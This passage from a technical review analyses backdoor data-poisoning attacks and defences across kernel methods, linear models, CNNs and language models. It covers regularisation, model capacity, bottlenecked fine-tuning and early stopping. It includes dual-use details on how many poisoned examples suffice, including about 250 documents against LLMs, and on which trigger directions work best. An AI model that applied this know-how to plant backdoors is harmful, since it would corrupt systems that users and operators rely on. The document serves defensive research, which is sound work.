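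The white square in MNIST has r² = 9. At c = 10, the attacker needs more than 319 poisoned examples when γ = 0.0005, but only 11 when γ = 0.05. A 6-by-6 square has r² = 36, which lowers these numbers to about 171 and 2. This fits the earlier finding that larger triggers leave fewer safe settings.

Real digits don't all sit at one point, but this matters less than it might seem when the patch is in an otherwise black corner. Differences in the strokes and the patch add up in the squared distance, so a new triggered 7 is q times as similar to a clean 7 as to the poisoned copy of the same 7. Differences in the strokes shrink both similarities by the same factor, so they don't change the sign of the score. Omitting the target class is more serious. Its clean examples carry the attacker's label, so any that resemble the triggered image help the attacker and lower the threshold.

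Granziol also measures the classifier's capacity by its effective degrees of freedom, which is the sum of σ/(σ + λ) over the eigenvalues σ of K. This sum roughly counts how many independent patterns the classifier can fit, and Granziol proves that it falls as the kernel widens. In the two-group example with 50 poisoned examples and c = 10 (in place of λ), it falls from 1.81 at q = 0.1 to 1.06 at q = 0.99. The classifier can give the two groups nearly independent scores at q = 0.1, but at q = 0.99 it can fit little more than one score, which the larger group determines.

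According to the same theorem, training error must rise as the kernel widens, but whether it does depends on the labels. If both groups had the same label, a wider kernel would fit them better, because each group would push predictions for the other toward the shared label. A wider kernel fits worse where labels change over short distances, which can happen with unpoisoned minority groups as well as poisoned ones.

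### Does a wider kernel make near-clones rarer?

Granziol writes the exponential kernel as exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between the triggered test input and the poisoned cluster, not the distance the trigger moves an image. A longer length scale ℓ means a wider kernel, and γ = 1/(2ℓ²).

When r is far below ℓ, the test input is what Granziol calls a near-clone of the poison. Its similarity to the poison, k₀, is close to 1, so the poison has nearly its full effect. But the score is almost flat around the input, because the score's squared gradient is proportional to r²/ℓ⁴, which approaches zero as r shrinks. A defender who looks for backdoors by checking whether the score is unusually sensitive to small input changes would miss this one.

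There is some evidence that near-clones arise in neural networks. Granziol trained a deep network on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned and measured the features in its last layer before the output. Clean images from each of the nine other classes were on average between 5.1 and 6.2 units from the centre of the target class. Adding the trigger reduced these averages to between 1.1 and 1.8 units. This result is also a reason to be cautious about applying the two-group example to networks, because a network learns its own measure of similarity and can learn one that separates clean and triggered images even if their pixels barely differ.

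Granziol's defence is a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which for the exponential kernel acts like a longer length scale. The inequality suggests that this makes the near-clone condition easier to satisfy, although Granziol says it makes it harder. If r = 3 and ℓ rises from 10 to 30, r/ℓ falls from 0.3 to 0.1, k₀ rises from 0.956 to 0.995 and r²/ℓ⁴ becomes 81 times smaller. The poisoned input is then closer to being a clone and leaves a weaker signal in the gradient. Granziol could still be right if the penalty also changed the learned features so that r grew faster than ℓ, but Granziol gives no reason in the remark to expect that.

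A wider kernel can still protect the classifier because, as ℓ grows, the clean examples also become near-clones of the triggered input, and they outnumber the poisoned ones. Granziol's assumption leaves out this influence of the clean examples. A wide kernel therefore makes a backdoor harder to create with a small group of poisoned examples, but a group large enough to succeed anyway leaves less signal for gradient-based detection.

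### The adaptability hypothesis

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, connect the trigger's success with the attacker's other aim of keeping clean accuracy high. They hypothesize that in an effective attack, adding the poisoned data hardly changes predictions on the original data, provided the poisoned data is far from the original data. They derived this hypothesis from kernel methods and then tested it on deep networks.

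The two-group example shows the same connection. With 450 clean examples, 50 poisoned ones and c = 10, the scores are:

| Similarity q | Clean input, after poisoning | Triggered input, before | Triggered input, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.98 | −0.10 | +0.82 |
| 0.5 | −0.96 | −0.49 | +0.69 |
| 0.9 | −0.89 | −0.88 | +0.08 |
| 0.99 | −0.80 | −0.97 | −0.63 |

Before poisoning, the clean input scores −0.98 in every row. When the groups are far apart, the poison leaves that score almost unchanged and the trigger works well. When they are close, the poison disturbs the clean score more and the trigger fails. (Granziol's formula gives a shift of 0.83 at the trigger in all four rows, while the exact shift ranges from 0.34 to 1.18.)

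The kernel determines what counts as far apart, so this depends partly on the defender. An attacker can respond by making the trigger stronger. Xian and colleagues proved a theorem about this for kernel smoothing, which predicts a similarity-weighted average of the training labels. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theorem as showing that a strong enough trigger can make up for a low poisoning rate as the dataset grows, without harming clean predictions. In the two-group example, kernel smoothing has the threshold m > q·n_c, the same as the limit for very strong regularisation. A stronger trigger lowers q, so fewer poisoned examples are enough.

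The direction of the trigger matters as well as its size. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) proved that for normally distributed data, the most effective trigger direction is the one in which clean inputs vary least. In a simulation, they drew 100 training points from two elongated clouds, poisoned 20% of them and trained a kernel smoother. The attack worked best when the trigger pointed at right angles to the line between the clouds, the direction in which the data varied least. They chose the kernel width by cross-validation, which tunes for accuracy on held-out training data, so the simulation shows what can happen to a defender who tunes for accuracy alone.

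They also proved that if clean inputs don't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction succeeds. The black corner of a digit image comes close to this case. But the theorem applies as the dataset grows without limit, and a kernel method normally needs ever narrower kernels to keep improving with more data. At a fixed width, a tiny trigger leaves q close to 1, and the clean majority still determines the prediction. Trigger size also mattered in their experiments with networks, where raising the brightness of a corner patch on CIFAR-10 from 15 to 30 on a scale of 255 increased the attack success rate from 87% to 99%.

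### When one poisoned example is enough

Peinemann and colleagues prove that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a regularised linear classifier if it is large enough. The attacker picks a random direction, which in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most clean inputs, and places one example far out along it. For an SVM trained with the usual loss, its length r has to satisfy

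r > ½ · (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

R is the maximum length of a clean input, τ bounds how closely any clean input aligns with the chosen direction, and C is the inverse regularisation strength. If the direction is exactly perpendicular to the clean data, τ is 0 and the condition becomes r > 1/√C. The attacker then needs an example only ten times as long to overcome regularisation that is a hundred times stronger.

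So λ alone gives no guarantee if inputs can be arbitrarily large. Pixel values have a maximum, which restricts attacks on image classifiers, and a defender with other kinds of data can impose a limit by clipping or rescaling inputs. A very large poisoned example should also be easy to spot, though Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether their attack would get past filters.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), however, finds that attack success peaks at a finite trigger strength in regularised linear classifiers trained on data drawn from several normal distributions. Past that point, the classifier fits the poisoned examples so easily that they fall in the flat tail of the loss, where they have little further effect on the weights. Experiments with ResNet-18 showed the same pattern. The attack of Peinemann and colleagues compensates for a weak effect on the weights by using a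 larger trigger at test time than in training.

The type of kernel matters too, because it determines which inputs count as similar. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) compares the Laplace kernel, a standard choice that depends only on distance, with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates the behaviour of very wide networks. On two classes of CIFAR-10, one optimised poisoned image gave an attack success rate of 85.2% against the neural tangent kernel. The same method reached only 11% against the Laplace kernel with ten poisoned images, even on the training data. The paper attributes this to the Laplace kernel being unable to learn the poison without losing clean accuracy. But the attack was designed for the neural tangent kernel, so one designed for the Laplace kernel might do better.

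### When stronger regularisation helps the attacker

In the two-group example, raising λ always makes the attack harder. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, studied a case where raising λ often makes the attack slightly easier. They trained a linear ridge classifier on random inputs, half labelled +1 and half −1 regardless of content. Before training, they poisoned a share θ of the whole dataset, taking examples only from the −1 half, adding a fixed pattern of strength α to each and changing their labels to +1.

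With almost no regularisation, the paper's formula for the average score of a new triggered input is 2α²θ / (1 + α²θ). The leading factor of 2 appears to be a mistake, because it makes the score approach 2 as the trigger gets stronger, although every poisoned example has the label 1. In the proof, the original labels cancel because they are balanced overall, but the poisoned examples all had an original label of −1. Removing the factor of 2 fixes the formula and doesn't change whether a given setting helps or hurts the attacker.

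Attack success depends on this average relative to the spread of the scores around it. A higher poisoning rate θ raises the average, so success climbs steeply at first and then levels off. Stronger regularisation (a higher λ) makes the weights less aligned with the trigger, but it also shrinks their random part, which reduces the spread. Granziol and Flynn found that the net effect had no consistent direction. With a ratio of pixels to examples like that of MNIST and a poisoning rate near 1%, stronger regularisation tended to help the attacker. For α = 3 and θ = 1%, the corrected average gives a success rate of about 76% with almost no regularisation and about 78% with very strong regularisation.

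Unlike in the two-group example, the clean examples here have random labels. They raise the score of a triggered input as often as they lower it, leaving no real pattern for regularisation to favour over the trigger. Strong regularisation protects a classifier only where the clean examples near the trigger mostly share a label different from the poisoned one. Most useful classification tasks have that property to some extent, so the random-label result doesn't contradict the SVM measurements.

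However, Granziol and Flynn saw a similar effect on real images. They trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of weight decay, the usual form of λ in neural networks. At ordinary learning rates and low poisoning rates, *less* weight decay made the attack weaker. This may be because such networks rescale their layers' outputs, so smaller weights don't necessarily make the classifier simpler. Smaller weights do make each training step larger relative to the weights, much as a higher learning rate would.

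The learning rate itself had a large effect on the attack success rate:

| Poisoning rate | Success, learning rate 0.01 | Success, learning rate 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 77.2% |
| 0.3% | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| 1% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| 3% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the lower learning rate almost entirely prevented the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.9%. At 1%, it reduced clean accuracy by about five points, and the trigger still worked nine times out of ten.

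## Does a smaller model refuse the trigger?

Besides regularising a model, a defender can reduce its capacity, hoping to leave enough to learn the real task but not the trigger. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalises this idea in a definition and two theorems.

### Room for a second rule

A model class is the set of all classifiers that one kind of model can produce, such as every linear classifier on 784 pixels. Suppose one classifier in the class, h*, labels every input correctly. An attacker wants the learner to find a different classifier that agrees with h* on clean data but gives the attacker's label to triggered inputs. This is possible only if the class contains more than one classifier that fits the clean data.

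Manoj and Blum measure that freedom with the memorisation capacity, which is the largest number k of separate irrelevant sets that the class can memorise. An irrelevant set is a set of inputs that never occur in clean data. The class can memorise k such sets if, for each of the 2ᵏ ways to give each set the label +1 or −1, it contains a classifier that produces those labels and still agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1.

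Learning theory usually measures capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a model class can label in every possible way. The memorisation capacity can't exceed it, because one input from each memorised set would form a collection that the class can label in every way. But it can be much smaller. The VC dimension depends only on the model class, while the memorisation capacity also depends on the real task and where the clean data lie.

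The theorems apply to two-class problems with no wrong labels in the clean data and a fair share of examples in each class. They assume that the trigger never changes an input's correct label and that the learner picks whichever classifier makes the fewest training errors. Under these conditions:

- If the class can memorise at least one set of triggered inputs that the attacker is able to produce, a backdoor attack exists. With probability at least 1 − δ, it succeeds on a share 1 − ε of triggered inputs, and it needs on the order of (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples, however many clean ones there are.
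- If the class can't memorise any such set, no attack succeeds.

The second result has a short proof. If triggered inputs sometimes occur in clean data, a classifier that gives them the attacker's label makes mistakes on clean data, which the definition of success rules out. If they never occur there and the attack works, the class can give them either label without losing accuracy on clean data, so it can memorise them after all.

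"No attack succeeds" therefore means that no attack succeeds without causing errors on clean data. A model with zero memorisation capacity might still learn a trigger by misclassifying a few clean inputs, and a defender might not notice those errors.

### The same classifier, with and without spare capacity

A small case shows how the linear example of Manoj and Blum works. Each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. In clean data x₁ lies between −1 and 1, x₂ is always 0, and the correct label is the sign of x₁. The trigger sets x₂ to 1. Now take the classifier

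sign(x₁ + 2t · x₂)

where t is +1 or −1, whichever label the attacker wants. On clean data the second term is 0 and every answer is right. On triggered inputs the second term is 2t, which outweighs any x₁, so the answer is always t. The memorisation capacity is 1.

If clean inputs instead fill the whole square, with x₂ also ranging from −1 to 1, any weight on x₂ tilts the boundary and puts some clean inputs on the wrong side, so the capacity falls to 0. The VC dimension is 2 in both cases because the classifiers are the same.

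Manoj and Blum show that a linear classifier's memorisation capacity is at least d − s when clean data occupy only s of its d input dimensions. If nine corner pixels are black in every clean digit, the capacity is at least nine, and an attacker could plant nine separate triggers with a label for each. They also show that the capacity is zero when the data fill a convex region of the full space and the attacker has to stay inside that region. Real images are far from filling the space of possible images, so a defender can't expect to reach zero capacity by choosing a linear model.

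Another of their examples is closer to what people mean by a smaller model. Inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and a classifier can switch its answer at most d times along that line. If the real task needs s switches, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because changing the answer at one extra point takes two switches. A model that allows seven switches for a task that needs one can therefore memorise at least three points. The vulnerability comes from allowing more switches than the task needs, and a defender rarely knows how many it needs.

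### ResNet-18 against ResNet-50

Neural networks in everyday use have a lot of excess capacity, so experiments can only compare networks that have more of it with networks that have less. Cinà and colleagues took pretrained versions of ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, which had been trained on a large photograph collection, and fine-tuned them on all ten classes of Imagenette with a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 256.

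| Network, epochs | Clean accuracy (5% poisoned) | Attack success (5% poisoned) | Clean accuracy (15% poisoned) | Attack success (15% poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 | 95.9% | 41.6% | 95.7% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-18, 50 | 97.4% | 52.6% | 97.2% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50, 10 | 97.8% | 72.0% | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-50, 50 | 98.8% | 80.7% | 98.9% | 95.1% |

At 5% poisoning, attack success ranges from 41.6% to 80.7%, and most of that gap comes from the network. Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raises attack success by 30 points at 10 epochs and by 28 points at 50. Training for 50 epochs instead of 10 raises it by 11 points for ResNet-18 and by 9 for ResNet-50.

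The smaller network is also less accurate on clean images, getting 4.1% wrong at 10 epochs against 2.2% for ResNet-50. A defender who chose it would accept nearly twice as many ordinary errors, and the trigger would still work on two images in five.

At 15% poisoning, the choice of network makes much less difference (about 6 points), and training length makes hardly any. This weakens the explanation that ResNet-18 lacks capacity, since it learns the backdoor well when there are three times as many poisoned examples. At 5%, it probably learns too slowly. ResNet-50 also has higher clean accuracy after 10 epochs than ResNet-18 has after 50, so it seems to learn everything, including the trigger, from fewer examples.

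The attack was also hard to learn because it moved each class's label to the next class. The network had to learn ten pairings, each from about a tenth of the poisoned images. A trigger with a single target class would probably be easier for ResNet-18 to learn. The table gives one figure per combination, with no measure of variation between training runs.

### Squeezing the update through a bottleneck

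A defender can keep a large model and restrict how training changes it. Zhu, Qin and colleagues tried this in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), using RoBERTa-base, a language model of about 125 million parameters pretrained on general text. The tasks were film-review sentiment (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and hate speech detection.

They started from three existing methods that freeze RoBERTa's own parameters and train a small set of additional ones. An adapter inserts small trainable layers between the existing ones, prefix-tuning adds trainable vectors that the model processes with the text, and LoRA adds a correction to selected weight matrices. LoRA builds each correction from two thin matrices, which limits its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can act.

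LoRA, adapters and prefix-tuning do not restrict a model enough on their own to keep it from learning a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues report that ordinary LoRA and adapters do not defend well under normal settings. They attribute this to the fact that adapters and prefix-tuning don't limit the rank of the update, while LoRA limits it only within each matrix. Even at rank 1, LoRA trains 1,536 parameters for a 768 by 768 matrix. Applied to two such matrices in each of RoBERTa-base's 12 layers, it trains 36,864 parameters, far more than a model needs to react to a few odd words.

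Zhu and colleagues therefore put one restriction on the whole update. They string all the additional parameters together into one long vector V and let a small network generate it:

V = Proj₂(σ(Proj₁(E)))

Proj₁ maps the vector E to a bottleneck of only a few numbers, σ is a nonlinear function, and Proj₂ expands the bottleneck to the full length of V. Training adjusts E and both projections.

The word attack inserted meaningless tokens such as "cf" and "mn" into sentences. On SST-2, with this network generating the adapter's parameters, a bottleneck of 32 gave 94.51% clean accuracy and a 97.15% attack success rate. With a bottleneck of 4, clean accuracy was 0.83 points lower, at 93.68%, and attack success fell to 8.11%. Very little of the backdoor can have survived, because Shen and colleagues found an attack success rate of 8.92% for an inserted word on a BERT model with no backdoor.

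Triggers that change the whole sentence were harder to keep out. These are the SST-2 results when the same kind of network generated LoRA's parameters:

| Bottleneck | Clean accuracy, added sentence | Attack success, added sentence | Clean accuracy, Bible style | Attack success, Bible style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94.56% | 100% | 94.67% | 85.96% |
| 4 | 93.96% | 98.36% | 94.01% | 61.51% |
| 2 | 92.37% | 65.13% | 92.59% | 58.77% |
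| 1 | 92.81% | 42.21% | 91.43% | 60.86% |

A bottleneck of 4 stopped the word trigger but had almost no effect on the added-sentence trigger. The 60% attack success rate that remained for the Bible-style trigger might mostly reflect errors the model would make without a backdoor, since Shen and colleagues found a 79% rate for poetry on a clean model.

More poison also weakens the defence, by an amount that depends on the trigger. With a bottleneck of 1, raising the poisoning rate from 2.5% to 12.5% increased the word trigger's success rate only from 10% to 14%. For a trigger based on sentence structure, success rose from 42% at a poisoning rate of 10% to 66% at 20%. Still, the sentence-structure trigger succeeded at least 86% of the time against the four data-filtering defences that Zhu and colleagues ran for comparison.

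### Why the bottleneck works

Zhu and colleagues explain their results by saying that the model learns the main task before the trigger, and a narrow bottleneck keeps it from learning the trigger. Their plots of the model's internal features fit this explanation. With a bottleneck of 256, negative reviews containing a trigger word were at first grouped with the other negative reviews, then split into four clusters, one for each trigger word. They stayed with the other negative reviews when the bottleneck was 1.

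But the bottleneck probably doesn't reduce capacity in the strict sense. V is a single vector and Proj₂ is trainable, so even if the bottleneck holds just one number, training can set Proj₂ so that multiplying it by that number gives any V. Training can therefore reach the same set of models with a bottleneck of 1 as with one of 256. Memorisation capacity depends only on that set, so it is also the same.

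What does change is the speed of learning. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Write V = Pa, where a holds the bottleneck's values after σ and P is the matrix of Proj₂. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to V, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes P by −η · g · aᵀ. With a held fixed, V therefore changes by

ΔV = −η · ‖a‖² · g

Training V directly would change it by −ηg. The bottleneck multiplies the learning rate by ‖a‖², a sum with one term for each bottleneck value. If those values are of similar size, reducing their number from 32 to 4 divides the effective learning rate by eight. Changing a also changes V, but only in as many directions as the bottleneck has values.

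Part of the protection may come from slower learning. Zhu and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate or training for fewer epochs also weakened most of their attacks, even with all of RoBERTa's parameters trainable. Training a narrow bottleneck at a proportionally higher learning rate would help separate the effect of slower learning from that of the bottleneck's small size.

### A rare pattern that nobody planted

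Whatever the mechanism, it does not depend on the rare pattern being malicious. Zhu and colleagues mixed the 6,920 training sentences of SST-2 with 464 news items from AG News, so that 6% of the data belonged to a second, legitimate task. They then trained one model on both:

| Bottleneck | Film-review accuracy | News-topic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94.56% | 95.42% |
| 6 | 93.47% | 89.82% |
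| 1 | 92.20% | 71.21% |

Narrowing the bottleneck to 1 lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on the main task and 24 points on the small task. On a single test set with the same mix as the training data, average accuracy would fall by less than 4 points, so a defender who looked only at that average would miss most of the damage to the news items.

### Thin networks

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) changed the size of the network. They worked with federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. Their attack used rare but natural inputs, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck", instead of a stamped trigger.

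For image classification on CIFAR-10, they compared a thin and a wide version of the network VGG-9. The thin version's convolutional layers were half the usual width, so most of them had about a quarter of the usual number of weights. To classify the sentiment of tweets, they used LSTMs (networks that read text one word at a time) with internal vectors of 25, 50, 100 or 200 numbers. The attacker labeled positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

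In both tasks, smaller networks were harder to backdoor. The LSTMs learned the backdoor easily at sizes of 100 and 200, and less easily below that. But the smaller models were also worse at their main tasks, and Wang and colleagues warn that a defender who chooses a low-capacity model will lose accuracy.

*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) similarly reports that VGG17, with 20 million parameters, reached a much higher backdoor accuracy than MobileNetV2, with 3.5 million, or the simpler ResNet20, when honest participants used a learning rate of 0.05. The paper explains that a larger network has the capacity to hold both the main task and the backdoor, so honest training erases the backdoor more slowly. How long a backdoor lasts matters less when one defender trains on a fixed poisoned dataset. The three networks differ in design as well as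 size.

### Do larger models need fewer poisoned examples?

The largest tests of the effect of model size used language models that generate text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, so larger models were also trained on more clean text. The attacker's documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish after the phrase.

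Souly and colleagues found that the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every size of model with 250, even though those 250 documents' share of the training tokens fell from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest. They measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. It rose by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text.

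The larger models therefore needed a far smaller poisoning rate but about the same number of documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects might balance, because more clean text could dilute the poison while larger models learn from fewer examples (they cite Bowen and colleagues, 2024, for the latter). Their own results offer only weak support for this. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text for each. The 600-million-parameter model with double its usual text and the 2-billion-parameter model with half were trained on similar amounts, about 24 and 20 billion tokens, and the attack was similarly effective on both. Neither the amount of clean text nor the size of the model made much visible difference.

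Model size could still have a modest effect. The experiments only narrow the required number of poisoned documents to between 100 and 250 for each model, so one model could need twice as many as another without the final results showing it.

The first theorem of Manoj and Blum also gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples that doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. That number rises with the VC dimension, but fewer examples may be enough, so the theorem doesn't show that larger models need more poison. In kernel ridge regression with a fixed λ, by contrast, the threshold in the two-group example grows with the size of the dataset, because the penalty, c = nλ, grows with it.

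None of these language models was a classifier. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Choosing whether to refuse is closer to a classifier's two-way decision. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the amount of clean data, but these experiments used only one model, so they couldn't measure the effect of model size.

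### Is parameter count the right measure?

Parameter count alone doesn't determine whether a model learns a backdoor. The logistic regression that Khan and Abusager trained on digits has 7,840 weights, and it learned the white-square trigger almost perfectly. RoBERTa-base is about 16,000 times larger, but with a bottleneck of 4 it did not respond to the trigger word.

Manoj and Blum prove a result that shows what can matter instead. Consider a linear classifier that has to give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero. Let γ be the margin, the largest distance that a linear boundary can keep from all the clean examples. A weight vector of length 1/γ is then enough for the clean data. Suppose the defender allows nothing longer, and the trigger moves an input by at most γ. To work on an input that scores −1 or below, the trigger has to raise the score by at least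 2, but it can raise it by at most

‖w‖ · γ ≤ (1/γ) · γ = 1

With enough poisoned examples in the data, the classifier can't fit the training set without error, and the defender can treat the leftover error as a warning. This argument doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so a model with a million weights gets the same protection as one with ten, as long as λ limits the length of the weight vector. The limit stops working once the trigger is longer than 2γ.

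*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares classifiers that learn their features, the internal quantities that the final decision uses, with classifiers whose features are frozen. Training can only reweight frozen features. In that case, a linear classifier gives the trigger direction a weight proportional to πα, where π is the share of one class that the attacker poisons and α is the trigger's strength. A triggered input moves by α along that direction, so its score shifts in proportion to πα².

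If we add a single unit that squares its input and points in the trigger's direction, its output on the trigger is α². Training gives the unit a weight proportional to πα², so the shift grows as πα⁴. With a hundredth of the poison, an equally successful attack needs a trigger 10 times stronger against frozen features, but only about 3.2 times stronger against learned ones. To first order in π, clean accuracy doesn't change in either case.

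Seddik and Seddik generated artificial data with the same means and covariances as the digits 3 and 8 in MNIST and poisoned 1% of one class. The attack success rate was 97% with the squaring unit and 15% without it. Their exact theory sets the unit's direction to the best one for detecting the trigger, which favours the attacker. When they let gradient descent find the direction, its overlap with the trigger was between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum. They also trained a neural network of fixed size, first with frozen features and then with learned ones. At every poisoning rate, the attack worked with a weaker trigger when the network learned its features.

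This suggests that a defender with a trustworthy pre-trained network may gain more by freezing its features than by switching to a smaller network. But freezing the features is not enough by itself, since the linear classifiers that Cinà and colleagues trained on AlexNet's frozen features still learned the trigger when regularisation was weak.

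## Does stopping training early keep the trigger out?

Early stopping prevents a model from learning whatever it would have learned last, so it works as a defence only if the model learns the real task before the trigger. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained from scratch fitted the poisoned images first. Zhu and colleagues, who ran the bottleneck experiments on RoBERTa, found that pretrained language models learn the task first.

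### Trigger first

Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. They trained a small image network from random initial parameters and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned training images separately. The loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones for all nine attacks, and for six of them it was almost zero after two epochs. With a patch trigger, the loss on poisoned images fell faster at higher poisoning rates.

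One argument is that an attack can hardly succeed unless the trigger is easy to learn. Clean photographs vary widely and some are hard to classify, so the network needs many epochs to fit them, whereas the poisoned images share a pattern associated with one label. If the trigger were hard to learn, the attacker would have to poison a larger share of the data.

In *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, the loss on poisoned images also fell faster in most cases, and faster still when the poisoning was stronger. The exceptions were some runs of the simple patch attack, where the loss on poisoned images was no lower than on clean ones. Shen and Sanghavi reported in 2019 that early in training, networks are more accurate on clean examples than on poisoned ones, but Li, Koren and colleagues point out that Shen and Sanghavi also studied only simple patch attacks. So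 networks trained from scratch usually, but not always, learn the trigger first.

If the network learns the trigger early in training, stopping early lowers accuracy and leaves the backdoor in place. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) describes a similar problem with poisoning that aims to lower accuracy. When the defender keeps the version of the model that did best on held-out clean data, the poisons that the network learns fastest result in the lowest peak accuracy.

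### Task first

When Zhu and colleagues trained a model on SST-2 with a word trigger, clean accuracy rose before attack success. They call the early period "moderate fitting" and the later period, when the model also learns the trigger, "overfitting".

*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had already reported the same order in RoBERTa. The trigger was the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die", which was meant to make the model classify negative reviews as positive. With fifty poisoned examples containing the title in a training set of about 67,000, the attack success rate reached 100% by the end of training. It climbed gradually, while accuracy on held-out reviews rose much faster and then levelled off.

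Zhu and colleagues measured how much a defender gains by stopping sooner. They trained all of RoBERTa's parameters on SST-2 with the added-sentence trigger, at a learning rate of 5 millionths, and with the Bible-style trigger, at 20 millionths:

| Epochs | Clean accuracy, added sentence | Attack success, added sentence | Clean accuracy, Bible style | Attack success, Bible style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
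| 15 | 94.62% | 100% | 94.29% | 87.28% |
| 10 | 94.89% | 99.89% | 94.23% | 86.18% |
| 2 | 93.03% | 86.95% | 94.01% | 72.15% |
| 1 | 90.77% | 35.20% | 93.79% | 61.84% |

When the trigger was an added sentence, training for 1 epoch instead of 15 cut attack success by 65 points and clean accuracy by 3.9 points. Most of the drop in attack success came from cutting the second epoch. A defender who stopped after two epochs would lose 1.6 points of clean accuracy, and the trigger would still work on 87% of sentences. After one epoch, the model makes 1.7 times as many mistakes on clean sentences as it does after 15, and the trigger still works on a third.

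Lowering the learning rate had a similar effect. These models all trained for ten epochs:

| Learning rate (millionths) | Clean accuracy, added sentence | Attack success, added sentence | Clean accuracy, Bible style | Attack success, Bible style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94.78% | 100% | 94.23% | 86.18% |
| 5 | 94.89% | 99.89% | 94.45% | 77.85% |
| 1 | 93.03% | 94.08% | 93.30% | 61.18% |
| 0.5 | 91.60% | 60.75% | 91.76% | 42.21% |

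Zhu and colleagues reason that many epochs at a low rate are roughly equivalent to a few epochs at a higher one. They report results for two pairs of settings in which epochs times rate is equal, with the added sentence as the trigger. Two epochs at a rate of 5 and ten epochs at a rate of 1 both gave 93.03% clean accuracy, but attack success was 86.95% with two epochs and 94.08% with ten. One epoch at 5 and ten epochs at 0.5 gave clean accuracy 0.8 points apart, but attack success was 35.20% with one epoch and 60.75% with ten. The product of epochs and rate therefore predicts clean accuracy fairly well and attack success less well. Fewer epochs at the higher rate gave lower attack success both times, though these are single results and the difference could partly be chance.

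The Bible-style trigger kept a success rate of about 60% with a narrow bottleneck. Some of that 60% probably came from the backdoor and not from ordinary mistakes, because the lowest learning rate in the table brought the trigger's success down to 42% at a similar clean accuracy.

Training for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate did not work in every case. When the trigger was a sentence structure and the task was sorting news by topic, neither reduced attack success much. Zhu and colleagues suggest that rewriting news text to fit the structure changes it so much that RoBERTa easily learns to recognise it.

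Early stopping also keeps the model from learning rare patterns that are legitimate. On the mixture of film reviews and a few news items, cutting training from ten epochs to one lowered film-review accuracy by 1.3 points, from 94.95% to 93.68%, and news accuracy by 8.9 points, from 92.79% to 83.92%. Reducing the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on the reviews and 24 points on the news.

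### What decides the order?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to pretraining. A pretrained model already has features useful for the task, so it can learn the task quickly, whereas the networks in the earlier study had to learn those features first.

In a small invented example of how this could work, a linear classifier sees two features. The task feature equals +s for the positive class and −s for the negative class, and the trigger feature equals a on poisoned inputs and 0 on clean ones. The attacker takes a share π of the training examples, all from the negative class, and gives them the trigger and the label +1. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and reduces half the average squared error.

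At first, training moves the score of a triggered negative input towards the attacker's label at a rate of πa², and towards its true label at a rate of (1 − 2π)s². The trigger therefore wins from the start if

πa² > (1 − 2π)s²

With 5% of the data poisoned, the model learns the trigger before the task only if the trigger feature is more than 4.2 times as strong as the task feature. If the trigger's strength is a = 5 and the task feature's is s = 1, the model learns the trigger first, but if pretraining doubles s, it learns the task first.

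A weaker trigger still succeeds eventually, because the poisoned examples are the ones the classifier keeps getting wrong. With a = s = 1 and 5% of the training examples poisoned, the scores of clean inputs have almost levelled off when the learning rate times the number of steps reaches 3. The trigger starts to work when that product reaches about 14. If a defender stops training between those two points, the classifier has learned nearly all of the task and does not yet respond to the trigger.

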